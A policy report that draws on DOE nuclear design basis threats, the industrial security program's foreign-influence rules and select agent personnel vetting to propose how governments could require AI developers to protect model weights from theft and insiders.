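| May 2003 | Design basis threat | More attackers than in 1999, with the largest force for sites that hold complete weapons |
| October 1, 2004 | Order 470.3 | A much larger threat, which sites had until October 2008 to meet |
| November 29, 2005 | Order 470.3A | About 25% fewer attackers at most sites |
| August 12, 2008 | Order 470.3B | Graded Security Protection replaces the design basis threat |
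| November 23, 2016 | Order 470.3C | The design basis threat returns; DOE revises it in 2020 and 2024 |
| August 5, 2026 | Order 470.7 | The NNSA keeps the design basis threat; other parts of DOE use site-specific threats |

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) attributes the tougher 2004 version to GAO's own recommendations, criticism from Congress and a new review of intelligence. DOE's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2005) replaced DOE's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2004) after less than 14 months. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported a 25% reduction, which it said did not apply to the Pantex plant, where contractors assemble and dismantle warheads, or to the office that transports them.

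DOE's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008) let requirements vary more from site to site. Lobsenz reported in *The Energy Daily* that POGO understood Pantex and the transport office would stay at roughly the 2004 level while some other sites' requirements fell. DOE's *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016) restored the old name. Both texts are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much else changed.

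Order 470.7 again moves away from a single threat, at least outside the NNSA. Other parts of DOE must now describe the number, equipment and tactics of the attackers to plan for at each site, using threat findings that a federal official has approved. Both orders bind contractors through their contracts. For example, Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory, added Order 470.7 to its contract on August 18, 2026, and the contract also lists Order 470.3C.

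### Intelligence or budget?

The 2003 threat was in most cases smaller than the one in the Postulated Threat. GAO found that only sites and operations handling complete weapons had to prepare for a force even close to the low end of the intelligence estimate. Other sites with Category I material had to defeat about as many attackers as in the early 1980s. DOE officials at all levels told GAO that concern about resources had played a large role in setting the threat. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

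DOE's Office of Security gave GAO several reasons for departing from the estimate. Officials said it applied only to complete weapons, but GAO rejected this because the text also covered weapons material. They also argued that the estimate described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while DOE needed to plan for attacks inside the United States over five. This is more plausible, since terrorists probably find it harder to organise in the United States than near a foreign base, but that distinction had been deliberately dropped from the 2003 estimate after the September 11 attacks. Finally, they said the estimate was a reference guide and did not bind policymakers. They were right, although DOE had copied the intelligence agencies' number exactly in its 1999 threat.

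The lower number is hardest to justify at sites where attackers might build an improvised nuclear device. DOE's own oversight office wanted these sites to meet the same requirements as weapons sites, because the worst case at both is a nuclear explosion.

The argument resumed when DOE lowered the threat its sites had to defend against in 2005. By then, security officials at five sites had made a preliminary estimate that meeting the 2004 version could cost an extra $384 million to $584 million over several years. In March 2008, the department's security chief, Glenn Podonsky, told Congress that even the reduced threat was based on intelligence that was "rather dated", as Lobsenz reported. POGO's Peter Stockton had a different explanation. "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules," he said in *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008).

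Both explanations could be partly true, and outsiders cannot settle the question because the documents are secret. But the timing of the 2005 cut favours Stockton's explanation. DOE reduced the number of attackers about a year after raising it, soon after the cost estimates arrived and almost three years before the sites had to comply. NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2010 also suggests that the higher requirements never fully took effect, since it included $749 million for physical security, partly to sustain operations at the 2003 baseline.

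A site can also reduce the cost by giving up the material. DOE expected to spend $464 million on storing and securing the most dangerous material at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory between 2007 and 2014, and over $800 million on keeping plutonium at Hanford through 2018. NNSA's *Design Basis Threat* describes consolidation as a way to reduce the number of targets and the expense. The agency removed its high-security material from Sandia in 2008 and planned to clear Livermore by 2012. An AI developer could similarly keep an unreleased model in one well-defended data center, but a model with millions of customers has to run in many places.

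A government can reasonably consider cost when it decides what operators must withstand. But if it adjusts its description of the attacker to fit the budget, nobody can see how much risk it has accepted. It would be better to publish, or at least record, separate descriptions of the attacker that intelligence agencies expect and the weaker attacker that operators must be able to stop for now. Order 470.7 allows only federal officials to accept a security risk, which is a useful rule for the gap between the two.

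### The same material under two attackers

Some private companies also store and process weapons-grade material, under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) found that the Commission required them to defend against a different threat from DOE's. The Commission assumed an attacker no stronger than a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and regarded anything beyond that as the government's responsibility. Its licensees also lacked the legal authority that DOE sites had to acquire fully automatic weapons. GAO argued that the material is equally dangerous wherever it is and recommended that both groups defend against the same threat, but neither the Commission nor the NNSA agreed with the recommendation.

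AI could easily end up with the same split. Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. If the government required strong protection for weights only on its own premises, a thief could try to steal the same weights from the company. GAO's principle seems right for weights, perhaps even more than for uranium, because the government's copy and the company's are identical. But the Commission had a point about private operators. A rule that requires a company to defeat an attacker it has no legal or practical means to defeat will lead to waivers, as happened at several DOE sites.

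### How far the other regimes name an attacker

The chemical rules described attacks, such as the subway release, more than they described attackers. They set no standard number of intruders that operators had to be able to defeat, and they left each high-risk site to describe its own attackers.

CMMC Level 3 names a type of attacker, the advanced persistent threat, which is a skilled, well-funded hacking group that keeps trying and adapts to the defences. The level's extra requirements come from enhanced controls published by NIST, the federal standards institute. A contractor therefore knows roughly what kind of attacker to defend against, but not how many people the attacker has or whether it has recruited one of the contractor's employees.

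In industrial security, the government classifies information by the damage its disclosure would do to national security, without considering who the attacker might be. Information is confidential if disclosure would cause "damage", secret if it would cause "serious damage" and top secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". This scale measures consequences, but a contractor cannot use it to judge whether a particular safe would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

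The select agent rules focus on insiders, because a scientist with authorised access could carry a pathogen out in a pocket. Besides the FBI's screening, operators with the most dangerous agents must assess each person's trustworthiness themselves. The rules do not specify an outside attacker.

### Should the attacker be explicit?

When an agency specifies the attacker a site must defend against, it can give the site more choice in how to meet its security objectives. GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2009) compared how DOE and the Defense Department protect nuclear weapons. The Defense Department required a 7-foot chain-link fence, while DOE let a site build any barrier that met the stated objectives, such as a wall or fence. DOE could then use computer models and mock attacks to test the whole system against the design basis threat.

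Specifying the attacker also makes a weak requirement easier to detect. GAO could show that the 2003 threat fell short of the intelligence estimate because both documents described the size of the attacking force. For chemical sabotage, by contrast, the 2003 version required sites to protect to "industry standards", and GAO had already reported that no such standards existed. A rule requiring AI developers to follow industry best practice against foreign spies could likewise rely on a standard that does not exist.

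The main arguments for leaving the attacker implicit are speed and stability. DOE took almost two years to replace a threat description known to be out of date, then changed the replacement twice before sites had met it. Hackers change their methods faster than gunmen do, so a detailed list of those methods could be obsolete on publication. A regulator that leaves the attacker implicit can require hardware login keys without first getting several agencies to agree on the size of a Chinese hacking team.

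Secrecy is another difficulty. Attackers can learn what they have to exceed from a detailed public threat description, but a developer whose security staff lack clearances can't use a classified one. DOE has partly solved this by issuing its *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024) in a classified version and a less restricted one, although neither is public.

Writing down the threat also does not guarantee that anyone will think carefully about it. At the military bases GAO visited, commanders had to adapt a national threat assessment to local conditions, but most copied it with few changes. Officials were reluctant to remove any threat in case it turned out to be real. A company would have an incentive to remove threats, because each removal would save it money. A regulator should therefore not let AI developers write their own threat assessments.

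The implicit approach is probably good enough for basic protection, because any competent list of measures will stop amateurs. But RAND's experts could not agree on the measures needed against a leading state, so a developer that has completed a checklist still knows little about whether it is safe from one. For the models that most need protection, the regulator should therefore define the attacker explicitly. It should describe the attacker's resources and access rather than particular hacking techniques, so that the description goes out of date more slowly.

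### An illustrative statement for model weights

The statement below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no agency has proposed it. Its attackers correspond roughly to those that RAND's SL4, SL3 and SL2 are meant to stop.

*A developer must be able to stop the attacker named for each class from stealing the weights in that class or secretly altering them.*

| Class of closed weights | Attacker | Required result |
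|---|---|---|
| High: the model could replace scarce experts in developing biological or chemical weapons, or automate most AI research | A leading state's intelligence service, with 100 specialists working for a year, several software flaws unknown to the defenders, one recruited employee who has authorised access, and control of one supplier | Denial of access to outsiders; no employee can copy or change the weights alone |
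| Medium: the model gives substantial help with such weapons or with serious cyberattacks, but could not replace an expert | A criminal group of ten specialists working for three months, with one unknown flaw; or a disgruntled employee acting alone | Denial of task: the attacker cannot complete a copy or make a lasting change |
| Basic: all other closed weights | One professional hacker working for two weeks with published flaws and stolen passwords | Containment: any copy stays inside the developer's network until the developer erases it, and the developer reverses any change before using the model |

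The high class's rule for insiders is adapted from DOE's two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with weapons material. Roll-up would also apply, so a developer could not move weights to a lower class by encrypting them if the named attacker could also reach the key.

Even the high class excludes the few operations that a top state gives its highest priority. As with the Commission's licensees, the government would be responsible for defending against those, and a named federal official would have to accept the remaining risk in writing. Unlike the reactor rules, the statement would not excuse developers from defending against foreign governments in general.

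Having defences ready in time would be harder for AI developers than it was for DOE. Most DOE sites expected to need two to five years to meet the 2003 threat, and a developer may release several models in that time. DOE dealt with the delay in September 2003 by giving existing operations time to improve but requiring new and reactivated ones to comply immediately. An AI rule could likewise require a developer to have the matching defences in place before it starts training a model it expects to reach the high class.

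Some models will still turn out to be more dangerous than their developers expected. If tests showed that the 5×10^25-operation model from the chemical example belonged in the high class instead of the medium one, defences meant for ten criminals would have to stop 100 state hackers. When a site's defences fall short like this, DOE requires compensatory measures, such as posting more guards or curtailing work until the site can protect the material. The developer could limit access to a handful of employees and take the weights off every server with an outside connection, which would delay the model's release.

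## Clearing the company: industrial security and foreign ownership

A foreign government that wants a developer's weights could buy influence over the company instead of breaking into its network. Of the six regimes, the National Industrial Security Program has the most detailed rules on such influence. The program protects classified information held by contractors. Before a company may see any of that information, the government examines who owns, runs and lends money to the company.

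A 1993 executive order created the program to replace separate schemes at various agencies. Its operating manual is a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, available online at eCFR. Five agencies share oversight. One of them, the Defense Department's Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), covers an estimated 90 to 95% of classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

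### From sponsor to clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A sponsor asks DCSA to clear the company. The sponsor is an agency or an already cleared contractor, and the company must need classified information for legitimate government work. Sponsorship can start as early as the bidding stage.
2. The company signs a security agreement with the Defense Department and discloses its foreign interests on a form called the SF 328.
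3. It appoints a senior management official, who answers for security and cannot delegate that responsibility, a facility security officer, who runs security day to day, and an insider threat official. One person may hold more than one of these posts.
4. These officials apply for personnel clearances at the level the company needs. Other powerful people, such as a majority shareholder, must either do the same or accept a formal board resolution that excludes them from classified information.
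5. DCSA deals with any foreign influence it has found and grants the facility clearance. The company needs a separate approval before it can store classified material on its own premises.

eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* also limits clearances to companies that are organised under US law, are located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. These conditions would complicate a clearance for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. DCSA can clear a US subsidiary separately from its parent, but if it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

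Excluding people would also work less well for model weights than for classified contracts. A defense contractor can keep a foreign founder away from one secret project while the rest of the business carries on, but an AI developer can hardly keep the chief scientist who is building a model away from it.

More than 12,500 facilities hold clearances. According to Jones in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, companies submit 1,500 to 1,700 new applications a year, and DCSA returns 67% of them as incomplete. The agency does not publish processing times. ISI, a private firm, says the average is 120 to 180 days or more, but it is developing software to catch errors in these applications and so has an interest in making the process look difficult.

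If anything, that range looks short for a company whose managers have never held clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that an initial personnel clearance in industry now takes 197 days at the secret level and 243 days at top secret. More than half of the top secret wait is for the decision, after the investigation has finished. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance in the meantime. Eight months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year and has to secure each one, but the company only has to be cleared once.

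### Reports and reviews

Once cleared, a company must report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI. It must also tell DCSA about lost classified information, suspicious approaches to its staff and adverse information about cleared employees. A cleared defense contractor must immediately report any break-in to a classified computer system and include a sample of any malicious software it has isolated.

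Most of these duties would suit AI developers with little change. An agency that receives reports from several developers can spot a pattern in recruiters' approaches that each developer alone might dismiss. Companies might hesitate to report their employees for fear of a lawsuit. The manual addresses this by citing a line of court decisions, starting in 1967, under which an employee may be unable to sue a contractor for defamation over a report the government required. A law for AI developers would need to provide similar protection.

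Each contractor must also run an insider threat program that meets the minimum standards in DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026). It must inspect its own security at least once a year, and its senior management official certifies the inspection in writing. DCSA then does its own reviews, which it may carry out without notice.

The program falls short on its reviews. Defense Department guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate an average facility would wait about 2.7 years. DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for each year a facility goes without a review.

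In 2023, DCSA told the Pentagon that it had the resources for only 25 to 30% of the oversight it was supposed to provide. Its preferred option included adding 230 industrial security representatives, the officials who conduct most reviews. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of DCSA's proposed options, saying the agency had not tied them closely enough to policy requirements. GAO found that the industrial security staff grew by 76 in fiscal year 2025, to 479, but 42 of the new staff went to headquarters.

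This backlog is weak evidence of whether DCSA could cope with AI developers, because there are so few of them. Reviewing ten developers twice a year would add 20 reviews to the 4,634. Finding reviewers who understand how a training cluster works would probably be harder. DCSA also relies heavily on contractors' honesty. It recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025 and learned of most of them from contractors' reports. Many were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system.

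### What counts as foreign influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to affect its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract.

DCSA considers the evidence as a whole. It looks at the size and source of any foreign stake, tracing ownership up through parent companies, and at whether a foreign government holds part of it. It considers the foreign side's record of spying on American targets and any security agreements between the two countries. It also checks whether the company has broken US laws or transferred technology without permission, and how sensitive the information is. No fixed percentage of foreign ownership puts a company under FOCI, so a small stake held by a hostile state could matter more than a large one held by a British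 pension fund.

A company that DCSA finds to be under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it and DCSA agree on a remedy. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while they negotiate in good faith, as long as no secrets appear to be at risk. The table lists the standard remedies for foreign ownership, from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign owner gives up | What the foreign owner keeps |
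|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to put anyone on the board | Any access to classified information, and any position that could influence classified work | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company | Access to classified information; at least one cleared outside director joins the board | Its votes and its seat on the board |
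| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A majority on the board and unauthorised access to classified information | One or two directors and a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Its voting rights, which pass to three cleared US citizens | Legal title, the financial benefits and a veto over a few major decisions |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Its voting rights and legal title, which pass to three cleared US citizens | The financial benefits and the same veto |

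DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives two examples of the milder measures. A company needs a board resolution if a British investor holds 10% of its voting stock but has no right to appoint a director. It needs a security control agreement if a Danish corporation holds 25% and can appoint a director.

A foreign parent choosing between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement must weigh its own control against its subsidiary's access to classified information. Under a special security agreement, the parent still helps run the business, but the subsidiary may need a "national interest determination" before it can see top secret or other especially sensitive information. DCSA makes the determination, and the agency that controls the information, such as the National Security Agency for cryptographic material, must agree. That agency has 30 days to answer or ask for clarification, according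 to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. A proxy agreement or voting trust avoids this restriction because the parent no longer runs the company, though it can still block a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the assets.

The people who take over the votes must be US residents with no previous ties to either company. All remedies except the board resolution also require a permanent security committee of cleared directors, a plan for separating the company's communications from its foreign owner's, and a yearly meeting with DCSA. A cleared subsidiary generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent.

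A foreign party can influence a company without owning shares, for example by lending it money or by being the customer that provides most of its income. DCSA may then ask the company to end or rewrite the agreement, find other customers, or show that it could survive without the foreign money.

Disclosing all of this is a burden. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) records industry's complaint that one question on the SF 328 covers any agreement with a foreign person. Answering it can take months of internal work on commercial deals irrelevant to security. Industry also wanted more than the current 30 days to report significant changes. An AI developer with business customers in dozens of countries would have the same problem on a larger scale, so an AI version of the form should probably ask only about agreements that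 bring in a lot of money or give access to weights, training methods or computing infrastructure.

FOCI rules are already moving beyond classified work. Under a DoD (2024) instruction, the department must assess who really owns certain contractors and whether any foreign influence needs a remedy. In May 2026, the department proposed a rule to add these assessments to its contracts. CODSIA (2026), a group of defense industry associations, accepted that the department should be able to see foreign influence over sensitive unclassified work, but objected that the proposal would extend a security process through many layers of contractors without clear enough procedures. Depending on how the final rule treats commercial products, an AI developer with no classified contracts could face FOCI review, but only if it sold to the department.

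### State investors in AI developers

Foreign states already own small stakes in leading AI developers. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's round in September 2025. Neither developer announced a board seat for these funds.

On those facts, a board resolution would probably be enough, although DCSA would give extra weight to the investors being governments. The board would name the fund, state how many shares it held, and certify every year that the fund could not access classified information. The resolution would not protect the weights, since they are not classified. A drafter borrowing this remedy would have to rewrite it so that the board certified that the investor had no access to closed weights, unpublished training methods or security plans.

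Larger deals would call for stronger measures. If a foreign state fund buys 4% of a developer and gets no board seat, a board resolution is enough. If the same 4% comes with a seat, a security control agreement fits better, and a director from outside the company would join a committee that decides what the fund's director may see. The fund might instead have no seat but also lend the developer $20 billion for data centers. If the developer could not train its next model without the loan, the fund could ask for favors that its 4% of the votes could not secure.

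FOCI rules cover this kind of influence, but the usual remedies would hurt AI developers. DCSA can ask a maker of radar parts to replace a foreign lender, but a developer that needs $20 billion would find few other lenders able to provide it. The government might have to accept the loan and limit what the lender learns, for instance by forbidding the developer to give technical briefings and keeping the lender's engineers out of its buildings. Proxy agreements and voting trusts seem less relevant for now, because they are for companies that a foreign owner controls.

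The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, chaired by the Treasury, can already examine foreign takeovers and some smaller investments, whether or not the company has a clearance. But it looks at particular transactions, and a developer could gradually come to depend on a foreign state through loans, customer contracts and data center leases, some of which the committee might never see. Under FOCI rules, a cleared company must report material changes in such ties, and even talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control.

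### Can the government classify model weights?

All these duties exist to protect classified information, so they would cover model weights directly only if the government could classify the weights, which it usually can't. Executive Order 13526, the basis for most classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers meet none of these conditions.

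Under the operating manual, information that a contractor creates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it also incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. A developer that thinks its new model should be secret can ask an interested agency to decide, and must protect the model as classified while it waits. The agency would have to refuse to classify an ordinary commercial model.

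An agency can get around this by contracting a developer to train a model. The developer then produces the weights for the government, and the agency can classify them. The same applies if the developer further trains a copy of an existing model on secret intelligence reports. But the original model remains private and unclassified, and a thief who steals it gets most of the capability. The developer can also refuse the contract, as it can under any rule that relies on procurement.

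The government could also take control of the weights. Regulation alone would not be enough, because the executive order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and a company's weights originate with the company. The government could buy the weights outright, but they are the developer's main asset and the price would be enormous. If it seized them, it would face a claim for compensation under the Constitution. A licence to use the model would be far cheaper, but it would leave the original weights in the company's hands.

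Congress could also change the law. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) proposes a new classification system that would treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. People working on these models would need federal clearances, and the government would audit the data centers. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive secrecy, would reserve the full system for this top tier. For mid-tier models, the government would enforce secrecy only for especially sensitive assets such as weights. Low-risk models would remain unregulated.

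This would solve the legal problem, but classification is poorly suited to a commercial product. A developer's engineers would need clearances to access the weights, and normally only US citizens can get them. Anyone who restates classified information or puts it into a new form must also mark the result as classified. If a model's weights were classified, a smaller model trained on its answers might have to be classified too, and it is hard to say where this would stop. Congress would have to write exceptions for nearly everything a developer sells.

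US law can make privately produced information secret. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy classify data on the design of nuclear weapons, and on the production and use of the materials that go into them, even if a private person generated the data without government help. It could therefore be illegal for a physicist to share a bomb design worked out at home.

The Act as it stands covers only nuclear matters, so few models would fall under it. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not be covered. If a general-purpose model had learned enough weapons physics to reproduce restricted designs, the department might have a claim over its weights, but the developer could then no longer offer the model to the public. The developer would probably remove that knowledge and release the model again with its other dangerous abilities intact.

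Extending the Act's approach to AI would also raise a free speech question that the courts have never fully settled. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Model weights are less obviously speech than a magazine article, and a law against stealing or leaking them would be easier to defend than one that stopped a developer from publishing its own.

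The simplest answer is probably a statute that requires developers to protect certain weights without classifying them. The select agent rules already do this for pathogens, which are dangerous but not secret. Such a law could borrow much of the industrial security program, including a senior official who cannot delegate responsibility, the review of foreign influence and the duty to report suspicious contacts. It would have to drop the requirement that an agency sponsor the company, because a dangerous model needs protecting whether or not an agency wants to buy it. The developer's tier would trigger the duties instead.

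### The classified work developers already do

Several developers do classified work, though outsiders can't easily tell which of them hold a facility clearance. The rules forbid a company from using its clearance in advertising, except to recruit cleared staff. A developer also doesn't always need a clearance, since a cleared cloud provider or contractor can host its model.

OpenAI's models run at Los Alamos, and in February 2026 the company announced an agreement to provide models for the Defense Department's classified networks, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. Anthropic said in June 2025 that agencies were already using a special version of Claude in classified settings, but it fell out with the Defense Department in early 2026 over limits on military use. That dispute points to another weakness of relying on contracts. If a developer's security duties come only from a contract, a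 dispute can end those duties even though the weights are just as dangerous.

Clearances would be useful to developers even without a contract for classified work, because cleared staff could read the government's secret assessments of who is trying to steal from them. The Department of Homeland Security has a program for sharing classified information with companies that run critical infrastructure, and it can sponsor their clearances itself. It can include a company under FOCI if the other oversight agencies agree on a remedy. CSIS recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which might open this route to them. Access to clearances would also make it practical for a regulator to give developers a classified description of the attacker.

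None of this protects the developer's own systems. About 8,000 cleared facilities are "access elsewhere" sites, whose staff handle classified material only at government buildings or other contractors' premises. An AI developer could easily be one of them. Its cleared engineers could work on a guarded copy of the model at an agency, then return to an office where the same weights sit on an ordinary corporate network. DCSA would have no reason to inspect that network, since it would hold nothing classified.

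## Vetting the people who can reach the weights: the select agent rules

An employee with permission to read a model's weights can steal them without breaking in. Personnel clearances cover such insiders only in classified work. The Federal Select Agent Program vets scientists because of the pathogens they handle, whether they work at a university, a private company or a government laboratory. That makes it the closest US precedent for vetting people with access to privately owned weights.

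Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers agents that threaten people, under 42 CFR Part 73. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service covers threats to livestock under 9 CFR Part 121 and to crops under 7 CFR Part 331. The two agencies share responsibility for agents such as anthrax that threaten both people and animals.

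### From the anthrax letters to Tier 1

Before 2001, federal rules covered transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories but not possession, so a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without telling the government. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Within weeks, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain people to possess select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added registration and checks on individuals. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains that a laboratory may not give anyone access until the responsible department has approved that person.

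In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist with a security clearance, had sent the anthrax letters. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. A separate panel, mostly psychiatrists, studied Ivins's records and found a history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known.

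The FBI's conclusion exposed a gap in the 2002 rules, which were better suited to keeping out strangers than to watching trusted experts. Ivins had kept working with anthrax for more than four years after the new checks began. In July 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13546, directing the agencies to designate the most dangerous agents as Tier 1 and consider stricter vetting for people who work with them. Tier 1 includes the organisms that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. He also directed the agencies to weigh the effectiveness of security measures against the harm to legitimate research.

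### Registration, inventories and losses

An organisation must register before it can hold a select agent. Its registration covers particular agents, places and people and lasts up to three years. It must also appoint a responsible official, who has the authority to act for the organisation and answers for its compliance.

The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024. Registration can be slow. Only three organisations applied that year and the program approved seven, so at least four had applied before 2024. An AI developer could not wait that long to give its staff access to a new model, so a regulator would have to register the company once and let it add models quickly.

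An operator must record which agents it holds in long-term storage, where it keeps them, and who takes them out and why. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* shows no thefts and nine losses in 2024. In one case the operator recovered the material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. Requiring immediate reports will produce false alarms like these, but letting operators wait until they are sure would give a real thief more time.

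Inventories are a weak defence against a scientist who knows the material, because they can take a tiny sample from a vial, put the vial back and grow more of the organism elsewhere without changing the count. Weights are even harder to protect this way, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A developer should therefore log every time someone reads or moves the weights, and report unexplained copying at once, even if it might be a badly configured backup.

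### The FBI's fixed disqualifications

Everyone who will have access to a select agent, Tier 1 or not, needs a security risk assessment. The FBI searches electronic records to see whether the applicant is a "restricted person" under 18 USC 175b, which means someone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
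- unlawfully uses controlled drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a formal finding of serious mental incapacity against them, or a past commitment to a mental institution
- is a national of a country that the United States lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, without being a US permanent resident, or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
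- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation.

The responsible department must refuse a restricted person. Under the U.S. Code, it may also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. An approval lasts at most three years, after which the person needs a new check, and anyone refused can appeal.

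In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people as restricted persons, a refusal rate of about 0.4%. The most common reason, in seven of the 18 cases, was unlawful presence in the United States. At the end of the year, 8,902 people held approvals.

People who know they would fail the check may never apply, so a low refusal rate does not make it useless. It is also fairly cheap, and officials have little room to favour anyone because the categories are fixed. But it covers only what is already in government records, so an insider who has never come to official attention will pass.

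### The operator's suitability assessment

For Tier 1 agents, the operator must also make its own assessment of each person. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends looking at the "whole person", including anything in the person's favour. An operator might check where someone has lived and worked, verify their degrees, confirm their visa status and look up criminal records. A minor conviction that doesn't count in the FBI's check could matter if the person tried to hide it. The guidance suggests asking referees whether the applicant has conflicting allegiances or might be vulnerable to coercion, and interviewing the applicant about anything missing or doubtful. For supervisors, an operator might also look at past grievances and how many of their staff have left.

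The assessment continues after a person gains access. The operator must train staff to report problems that could affect their own suitability or a colleague's, and have procedures for acting on the reports. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes a certifying official, ideally someone outside the employee's chain of command, who confirms that the person meets the operator's standards, and a reviewer who monitors the program and gives the responsible official a second opinion. Government inspectors read the plan and records and interview staff, but the operator pays for the program and decides who is suitable.

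Much of this vetting is optional. The rules do not require drug tests or credit checks, and a small operator can let its responsible official also serve as the reviewer. Two operators could therefore reach different decisions about the same scientist. An AI developer would also face pressure to approve a brilliant researcher whom a rival would hire. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring an independent reviewer and letting inspectors reopen decisions that look careless.

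Peer reporting has the opposite weakness, since colleagues may keep quiet out of loyalty or report someone out of dislike. It works better when a report leads to a conversation or a temporary restriction than when it ends a career. Neither kind of vetting does much to prevent honest mistakes, such as when the Army's Dugway laboratory shipped live anthrax.

### The cost to research

Scientists worried that the rules would drive people out of the field. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, PNAS, 2010) tested this by analysing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. The comparison group was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

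Most of their measures improved after 2002. Scientists published more papers a year on both agents, more new authors entered the field, and more institutions worked together. However, authors also left select agent research faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Most strikingly, the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding fell, which meant the cost of a paper rose two- to fivefold.

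That increase is probably an upper limit on what the rules cost. The government greatly increased spending on biodefence after the letters, and some of that money would have gone to things other than papers. In an invented example, funding rises from $10 million to $100 million a year, much of the new money goes into buildings, and output rises from 50 papers to 200. Papers per million dollars then fall from five to two without the rules costing anything. The study also covers only two agents and predates the Tier 1 suitability rules, which the agencies issued in 2012.

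There is less evidence from later years. In 2024 three organisations left the program because they no longer needed select agents, and registrations still rose by four overall. The burden does not seem to be driving out many current operators, but these numbers exclude anyone who chose another line of research to avoid it. For an AI developer, the burden would probably be mainly delay, because a new engineer could not work on the weights while waiting for approval.

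### Clearances and watchlists

A personnel clearance involves a much deeper investigation than the FBI's records check. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, divide it into six steps:

1. An employer makes a conditional job offer and an agency or cleared contractor sponsors the clearance.
2. The applicant completes a long questionnaire and may give fingerprints.
3. The agency screens the answers against databases and may grant temporary access.
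4. An investigator checks records and interviews references and, if necessary, the applicant.
5. An adjudicator weighs the results against national guidelines, which cover such matters as debts, foreign ties and handling of sensitive information.
6. The person enters continuous vetting.

Continuous vetting largely replaces the old practice of reinvestigating people every five to ten years. An automated system regularly searches for signs of risk in seven categories of data: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. People with clearances must also report certain changes in their lives and worrying behaviour by others. Continuous vetting would suit AI developers because a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee years after the original check.

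A clearance is slow to get, mostly closed to non-citizens, and does not replace the employer's judgment. The Federal Select Agent Program lets a laboratory use a clearance investigation as part of its suitability program but warns that it may not cover everything the laboratory needs to know. Ivins held a clearance, which is a good reason for that caution.

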